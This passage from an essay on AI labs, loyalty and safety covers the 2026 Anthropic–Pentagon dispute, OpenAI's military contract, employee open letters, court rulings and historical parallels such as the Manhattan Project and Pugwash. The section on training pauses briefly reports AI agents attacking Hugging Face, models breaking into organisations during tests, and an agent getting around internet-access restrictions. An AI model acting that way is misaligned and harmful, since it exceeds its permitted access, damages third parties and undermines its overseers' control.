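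He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and objected only that today's models are not reliable enough to control them. He had offered to work with the Department to make the models more reliable, but by his account it had not accepted.

### From a deadline to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

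Amodei refused publicly a day before the deadline. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the firm a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and said the military would move to "a better and more patriotic service". He announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

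The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the letter plainly applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the Department.

Betrayal can only come from one's own side, so Hegseth was treating Anthropic as an American company that had failed in its duty to the country. Judge Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding security flaws.

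### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that letting each supplier set its own conditions would weaken democratic control, because private executives would have a say in which lawful operations the country could carry out. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can remove Amodei. Commanders also would not want to depend on a call to a supplier during an attack. Michael said that Anthropic had told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

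In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier creates uncertainty about military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of AI that the military depends on.

Anthropic's best reply is that the law can be a poor guide when technology changes quickly. If Congress wrote the rules on buying personal data before AI could analyse it on a huge scale, the lack of a ban does not mean that voters approved of mass surveillance. A limit in a contract can protect people until Congress decides. A developer may also know its product's faults better than the customer does, so refusing an unsafe use is different from second-guessing a military decision. Anthropic did not claim a right to keep the contract,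 so the Department could look for another supplier if it disagreed.

The government's argument is a good reason for the Department to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using it for civilian work, because that use would not interfere with any military operation.

Both sides appealed to the nation but meant different things by it. Hegseth spoke of loyalty to the armed forces and the commander-in-chief, while Amodei spoke of loyalty to democratic values. Amodei's position resembles the attachment to democracy that Mußotter distinguishes from attachment to the nation. He also supported lawful foreign intelligence but opposed mass surveillance at home, which is hard to explain by equal concern for all people. He may have been following a legal distinction, since American law also gives Americans more protection.

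Both sides also had interests at stake. The Department may have wanted to show its other suppliers what happens to a company that refuses. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its reputation, especially with employees who had joined because of its stated values. It told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Still, it refused after hearing the threats, and later estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Refusing under threat is better evidence of conviction than a promise that carries no risk, although Anthropic may have expected the courts to protect it.

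### OpenAI takes the contract

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Department. Sam Altman said the agreement included OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. He also asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

The contract language OpenAI then published was less clear. It allowed "all lawful purposes", and its ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or the Department's own policy required human control. The Department could therefore loosen part of the limit by changing its policy. Anthropic's limit did not depend on the Department's policy.

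Amodei attacked the agreement in a message to his staff that leaked a few days later. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Department of lying about them. He later apologised for the tone of the message. He may have been right about the safeguards, but he was also judging a rival that had just taken his company's place.

On 2 March Altman said the agreement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI announced stronger wording. The new terms prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had warned about. By July, OpenAI was describing its limits more simply. It said its contracts did not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits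 on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

If OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the Department punished one company for terms it accepted from another. That would suggest it cared about who asked or how publicly they asked, as well as what they asked for. But if OpenAI's contract still ties the weapons limit to the Department's policy, the difference in terms could explain the different treatment. OpenAI's short description isn't enough to tell which is true, because it may leave out conditions in the contract.

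### Staff who sided with a rival

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*, which staff of either company could sign by name or anonymously. The signatories asked their leaders to put aside their differences and join in refusing to let the Department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

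The signatories argued that the Department was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in. They hoped the letter would show each company where the other's staff stood. Askell and colleagues describe the same problem of trust between rivals.

TechCrunch counted more than 300 signatures from Google employees and more than 60 from OpenAI employees on 27 February. By 2 March there were nearly 800 from Google and almost 100 from OpenAI, according to CNBC. Much of this growth came after OpenAI announced its agreement, so the OpenAI employees who signed later were objecting to something their employer had already done.

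The signatories were still a small minority. Google's parent company employs roughly 190,000 people, so its signatories made up less than half a per cent of the workforce. At OpenAI, with several thousand employees, they were probably a few per cent. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Employees had loyalty and money at stake then, whereas in 2026 they were supporting a competitor's position and risked annoying their own managers. Many people who agreed with the new letter may also never have seen it in the few days before OpenAI signed.

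Some staff then filed court briefs. Judge Lin cited one by 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand the technology. She used it to support her finding that the punishment would discourage people from speaking. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in a personal capacity in the Washington case on 13 March, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

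The briefs show that some employees would publicly defend a competitor's right to set limits. They had reason to do so even if they felt no loyalty to Anthropic, because a government that can punish one lab for its views could later punish their own lab.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, announced her resignation on 7 March, writing that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She thought AI had an important role in national security, and said her decision was "about principle, not people". Her main complaint was that OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining its safeguards.

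Kalinowski resigned and voiced her objections, but spoke warmly of Altman and her team. Her case suggests that people can leave a company without losing their attachment to colleagues. OpenAI had strengthened the surveillance terms five days before she resigned, so her resignation cannot have caused that change, though objections from other employees may have contributed.

### Two courts, two answers

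The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to bring two cases. Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and ruled against it in August. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the second. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the judges as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. The court upheld the second designation in September by two votes to one.

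| | California district court, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

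Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the Department had it. The limits had also been in place for two years without anyone calling them a risk. Officials first raised a possible designation after the dispute reached the press, and acted the day after Amodei publicly refused.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude simply by training it to refuse some tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the law he was applying made those intentions irrelevant.

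Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had given a similar incident much less weight. That incident involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

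The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two designations had different outcomes because they rested on different laws, but that doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority found no connection between the second designation and Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. The government's lawyers had told Lin that the government would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. The best test would be a similar company that quietly refused the same terms. If the Department only let that company's contract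 lapse, Anthropic's public criticism probably explains why it was designated.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

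As of early December, the full court does not appear to have ruled. The Department can still exclude Claude from its contracts, but Lin's order prevents it from enforcing the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because of its terms of service. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reprints his claim that those terms ruled out weapons development, but RedState lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic allowed. In those remarks, Michael argued that the Department could not rely on a supplier that refused things it needed, and he did not mention patriotism.

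### Google's earlier promise

Google's staff had won a similar argument eight years earlier. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees, a number that later grew to about 4,000, signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

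Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than the staff had asked for, because Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

The contract was small for Google, but internal emails published by The Intercept showed that it could have grown to $250 million a year. Later in 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited its new principles as one reason, and said it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required. Google therefore gave up some business, though probably less than the Pentagon contract's full value, since it might not have won the bid.

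The promise lasted until February 2025, when Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post that described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Employees had appealed to Google's values in 2018 to keep it out of weapons work, but its leaders now cited democratic values in explaining why they had dropped the pledges. Military customers had also become more valuable by then, which gave Google a commercial reason for the change.

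Project Maven continued without Google. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that the software company Palantir now sells a system derived from it that supports command decisions and helps identify military targets. The American military and NATO use the system, and on 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal for it worth about $300 million.

### What the contracts can and cannot do

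In 2026, OpenAI's staff and other critics got clearer wording on surveillance, at least on paper. Anthropic kept both of its limits but lost the Department's business. The Department did not publicly drop its demand for "any lawful use", and no new federal law settled either question. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses of AI. Such a law would be more durable than a company's policy because it could bind every supplier.

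Contracts are also hard to enforce when the work is secret. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the Department were purely contractual, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used the model. OpenAI said it would keep its models in the cloud and involve employees with security clearance, which might give it a better chance of noticing a violation. But an employee who noticed one could still have to choose between keeping the secrecy the government demanded and defending the limits her company had promised.

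The dispute was about how customers use finished models, so it provides little evidence about whether identity makes labs spend less on safety or train new models faster. Anthropic could have tested its models carefully or rushed to train the next one, regardless of which military uses it accepted.

A rival can quickly take work that another company refuses. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers, and OpenAI signed within hours. A company that expects this may decide that refusing will change only who gets the money. This resembles the reasoning of a lab that keeps racing because its competitors will go ahead anyway. The resemblance is limited, because a rival with a finished model can replace a supplier almost at once, while a lab that is six months behind needs time to catch up.

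*We Will Not Be Divided* tried to remove this excuse by getting the companies to refuse together. OpenAI signed anyway, though it claimed to keep similar limits. A dispute over timing would be more relevant to racing. If a government demanded a new model before its developer had finished testing it, and a rival offered to deliver sooner, the developer would have to choose between its safety work and the contract.

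## Loyalty to a profession across companies and borders

The Google and OpenAI employees who signed *We Will Not Be Divided* supported a competitor's position. Many people who build AI at rival labs trained in the same university departments, read the same papers and have worked together. They may think of each other as colleagues even while their employers compete.

In the race models, loyalty to a shared profession could make AI development safer in two ways. A team minds losing less when it feels some kinship with its rival. This lower enmity makes it less willing to give up safety for speed. Developers may also trust people they see as colleagues. A researcher who has worked with a rival lab's staff knows something about how they test models, and this trust can make caution the better choice.

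But a profession can also push its members to go faster if it most admires being the first to solve a hard problem.

### What ended the fighting at Robbers Cave

Muzafer Sherif, the psychologist who led the 1954 Robbers Cave experiment, set two groups of boys, the Rattlers and the Eagles, against each other in a tournament and then tried to reconcile them. He began by bringing them together for meals and films, but the boys threw food at each other during the meals.

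Next, the staff created problems that neither group could solve alone. They blocked the camp's water supply, offered a film neither group could afford by itself, and pretended the truck fetching lunch wouldn't start, so both groups had to pull it with a rope. At the end of the tournament, about 6 per cent of the friends the Rattlers chose and 8 per cent of those the Eagles chose were boys in the other group. After the shared tasks, the figures were 36 and 23 per cent.

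The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from the end of the tournament or from more time together. It included only 22 boys, all from similar backgrounds, and the staff manipulated them throughout. Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes an earlier attempt by Sherif in New York State in 1953. Those boys made friends before the staff split them up, and they would not turn on each other even when the staff tried to provoke them. Sherif stopped that experiment early.

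Sherif's failed experiment may be the better guide to AI labs, since many of their researchers were friends or colleagues before they became competitors. His successful experiment is less encouraging than it looks, because he ended the tournament before he reconciled the groups, whereas rival labs would have to cooperate on safety while still competing for customers.

Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and colleagues later proposed the common in-group identity model, in which shared tasks reduce bias between groups by changing whom people count as "us". In an experiment published in 1989, they put students into groups of three, then brought the groups together in pairs. They used seating, names and other cues to encourage the six students to see themselves as one group, two groups or separate individuals. Students encouraged to see one group showed less bias than those encouraged to see two, mainly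 because they liked the members of the other original group more. Those encouraged to see themselves as individuals also showed less bias, but because they liked their former teammates less.

These groups had existed for less than an hour, and real loyalties are harder to dissolve. Hornsey and Hogg (2000) found that science and humanities students were more biased against each other when asked to think of themselves only as members of their university than when they could also identify as science or humanities students. Gaertner and Dovidio have since accepted that people can belong to a wider group without giving up a narrower one. An appeal to "AI researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI" may therefore work better than one that asks them to forget their employers.

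Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel raised a different objection in 1999. People tend to assume that their own group best represents the wider group it belongs to, so sharing that wider group with rivals can give them a new reason to look down on those rivals. If Anthropic's staff think that a proper AI researcher behaves the way they do, they may judge OpenAI's staff more harshly as fellow professionals than they would as strangers.

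Joint work between labs at least gives their staff something to agree on. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic found weaknesses in areas including how OpenAI's models handled requests for harmful help. OpenAI reported that the findings generally matched its own research priorities. OpenAI didn't measure whether the exercise changed what the two companies' employees thought of each other.

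### Why most atomic scientists stayed

The Manhattan Project tested professional loyalty under much greater pressure. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was far behind. Most of the scientists didn't see this intelligence, but after Germany surrendered in May 1945 they no longer had to fear a German bomb.

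Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after a senior colleague told him that Germany had given up its bomb project. He is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. In an essay published 40 years later, in 1985, he recalled that the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, had said at a dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat also had personal reasons to return to Europe, since he had lost contact with his wife in Poland.

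Rotblat wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had few moral doubts and were happy to let others decide how to use their work.

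Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, later regretted not leaving when Germany surrendered, and said that nobody he knew had even considered it. His account fits a criticism of Akerlof and Kranton's model, which is that identity can affect what people notice before they weigh their options. But the war with Japan continued, so many scientists would have had a reason to stay even without any attachment to their team or field.

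### A report and a petition

In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, before representatives of the United Nations. The committee warned that such an attack would make it harder to agree on international control and could start an arms race.

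Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, belonged to the same profession as Franck but reached the opposite conclusion. They replied that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman, which 70 people at the Chicago laboratory signed. They asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to consider his moral responsibility before deciding. Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation at Los Alamos. Groves held on to the petition until the beginning of August, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

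A poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July shows how far they disagreed.

| What they thought the United States should do | Share |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective militarily | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but not use it in the war | 11% |
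| Keep it secret and not use it in the war | 2% |

The most popular answer was ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could have meant an attack. The petition also came too late to put much pressure on the government. Its final version is dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test, and by then the army no longer needed the Chicago scientists to finish the weapon.

They had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. Scientists from several of the project's laboratories campaigned against a bill that would have left the armed forces with a large role in atomic energy. In 1946, Congress instead passed a law that put a civilian commission in charge.

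### What Pugwash achieved

Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Rotblat helped organise the meeting and the long series of conferences that followed. The meetings were private and the participants attended as individuals, which let them explore ideas that their governments had not approved.

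At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors. The two governments discussed the idea in negotiations, but the treaty they signed in 1963 didn't cover underground tests, so it didn't need the stations. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits contact between scientists with helping to persuade Soviet leaders that missile defences would encourage both sides to build more missiles. The two countries limited those defences by treaty in 1972.

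Both governments had other reasons to sign, including the cost of missile defence. Soviet delegates to Pugwash needed permission to travel, and some had close ties to the leadership. This made them less independent but more useful, because someone in Moscow would listen to them when they got home. The scientists could stay loyal to their own countries and still help find an agreement that served both.

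### Where AI workers get their influence

AI researchers work for companies that compete for their skills, whereas in 1945 the atomic scientists' main employer was a government at war. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveys six years of efforts by AI workers to influence their employers, governments and one another. He attributes their successes to a coherent shared culture and to the strong bargaining power they had because employers could not find enough AI talent.

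To influence their employer on safety, workers may need both to agree with each other and to be hard to replace. An employer can ignore a letter from workers who agree but are easy to replace. Workers who are hard to replace but disagree can each demand higher pay, but they will struggle to demand a safer product as a group.

Dario Amodei thinks companies still respond to what recruits want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates might mention a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also has an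 interest in presenting his company as a good influence. But if he is right, researchers can affect a rival's behaviour by choosing where to work.

This power may not last. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). People still check the results and decide what to build, so their work may be more valuable than before. But if AI could also do the research, a lab would lose much less when its staff walked out. Researchers who fear automated AI research would do better to use their influence before it arrives, because they would have the least influence afterwards.

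### The letter from inside the labs

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Their one request was for the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

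The statement was for employees of frontier AI companies, including executives, but not for academics or campaigners. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs a smaller lab called Safe Superintelligence, as Simon Willison noted on his blog.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatories on the first day. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 two days later, and by 19 September there were 1,386, so more than four-fifths had signed by the day of publication. The number barely grew in August and September, although a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation drew much more attention to the subject. The organisers may have reached most willing employees before publication, or may have stopped looking for more.

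In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a guess by Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees. Her guess implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees, and would be too high if all of Google were counted instead of just its AI lab. Even so, 8 to 10 per cent is a much larger share than signed *We Will Not Be Divided* at Google.

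The new letter was also easier to sign because it criticised no employer and didn't ask anyone to refuse a contract or delay a model. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, and suggested this might reflect the regulatory environment. The government had recently forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one model, and Anthropic had suspended two for several weeks to comply with export controls. Mowshowitz endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, but would have gone further. He stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for a future slowdown and weren't asking for one immediately.

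The letter did not require any company to change its plans, but it may have affected trust between labs. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An OpenAI researcher who read this could see that senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they faced the same problem. The day after publication, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

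This doesn't show that any of them would hold back if the others did. A chief executive can sign a request to the government without his company losing anything, and may do so because he expects the government to refuse. The ordinary employees' signatures are somewhat better evidence of concern for people outside their own lab, because a coordinated slowdown could reduce the value of their shares.

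### Pauses that followed accidents

Some labs did pause training that summer. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Both companies had just suffered serious security failures. On 20 July, eight days before the letter came out, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up badly. OpenAI paused more of its training in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

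These failures are enough to explain the pauses. A company whose agents have attacked other businesses faces lawsuits and investigations if it carries on as before, whether or not its employees signed the letter. The letter may have made it easier for staff to argue for a pause, but there is no public evidence that it did. A pause at a lab that had not had an accident would be stronger evidence of the letter's influence.

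### Two pledges to let outsiders in

Amodei took up the letter's phrase in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that labs had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable, so that safety work could keep up. Two things had convinced him, the growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

- each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee;
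- labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman replied the same day, calling evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and adding, "we will do the same", as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

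The promise proved harder to carry out. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Both companies also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

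The table compares the arrangements the two companies had announced by December. The details for Anthropic come from Reuters. Those for OpenAI come from the company's announcement, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the most access? | Six employees of METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with a separate task |
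| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Material chosen for each task, such as training data and unreleased models |
| Whom can they talk to? | Not stated in the report | OpenAI chooses the staff, at least for Apollo and Transluce |
| Can the company stop publication? | No, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | It varies: Apollo may report unfavourable findings, but Transluce may not publish results about internal models |
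| Do they check whether the company keeps its own safety rules? | Yes, METR can report on its practices | No, according to Mowshowitz |

Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise. But Mowshowitz thinks neither lab has provided full employee-like access, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators much less access than it gives METR. OpenAI's programme is a pilot, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than Altman had offered. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones was the harshest critic, and disclosed that its parent organisation was suing OpenAI.

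Altman's quick reply looks like the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for. However, OpenAI said its assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued the company the week it announced them, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI was responding to a rival's example and how much to politicians and prosecutors.

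Anthropic has also tried limiting its own speed, with a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's wait absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude separated the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, he reasons, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in a quote published by Freedom Bunker that Amodei's rules would give regulators too much power and let the biggest labs keep others out.

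### When colleagues work with outsiders

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked across company boundaries. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to inspection, and Tomek Korbak dealt with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers disputed this. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni recalls being told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing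 the company's intellectual property.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the three shared. A company has to protect its secrets, and loyalty to a profession doesn't entitle an employee to give them away. But information about how a model misbehaved can be both a trade secret and what other researchers need to prevent an accident. An employee who identifies with the whole field may think it natural to share that information, while her managers may consider it disloyal.

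The case also shows the limits of the bargaining power Belfield described. Balesni and Korbak were lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring AI reasoning, so they would have been hard to replace, but OpenAI dismissed them anyway. Losing safety researchers may hurt a lab less in the short run than losing the people who make its models more capable. The three warned that their dismissal had already made former colleagues more reluctant to speak.

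### Scientists in China and the West

AI's closest counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The first took place in England in October 2023, and later ones in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Its leading figures include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Their statement recalled how scientists and governments had worked together to avoid nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. In Venice that September, they called for research into how to check whether other countries keep their AI safety promises.

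These statements show that prominent scientists in rival countries can agree on which dangers matter most, but a common identity may not have produced the agreement, because the organisers invited people who were already worried. The participants also don't control how much computing power Chinese or American labs devote to safety. Their influence, like that of the Soviet delegates to Pugwash, depends on who listens to them at home. The Chinese and American governments opened an official dialogue on AI in September 2026, but no public evidence links that decision to the scientists' meetings.

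Contact between ordinary researchers has become harder. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that it believes support China's military. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States because they might reveal secrets.

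Suspicion also affects scientists who have already moved. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, although 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. People with ties to both countries could help each side understand the other, but those ties also expose them to suspicion. The respondents volunteered, so the survey may have attracted the most worried scientists.

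Secrecy would remain a problem even with open borders. If American labs struggle to share information about accidents with evaluators they chose themselves, they are unlikely to share it with Chinese scientists. Some safety knowledge, such as methods for testing whether a model deceives its users, is less sensitive than training details and would be easier to exchange.

A wider group can still exclude some people. Amodei proposes bringing democratic labs together first and turning to authoritarian governments afterwards, "to the extent this is possible". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called his proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Global Times belongs to the Communist Party and had its own reasons to attack an American company that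 supports export controls. Even so, an alliance could make democratic labs more careful with each other and a race with China more hostile.

### Whether safety spending has followed

More than four months after the letter, there is little evidence that it led any lab to commit money or staff to safety. On 14 August METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments from the previous six months. The letter had been out for only 17 days, so it can't explain most of that money. Donors were evidently already worried about the same risks.

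Anthropic's transfer of staff to security, alignment and monitoring is the largest change a lab has reported since July. But the company had also had its own accidents and had listed its shares in November, and Amodei gave other reasons for slowing down. The six METR employees at Anthropic and the six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI are a small investment by comparison, although they may find problems that a much larger internal team would miss.

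Google researchers also signed the letter, but the company released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This pace suggests that the signatures had not slowed Google down much, though it doesn't prove that Google tested any of the models carelessly.

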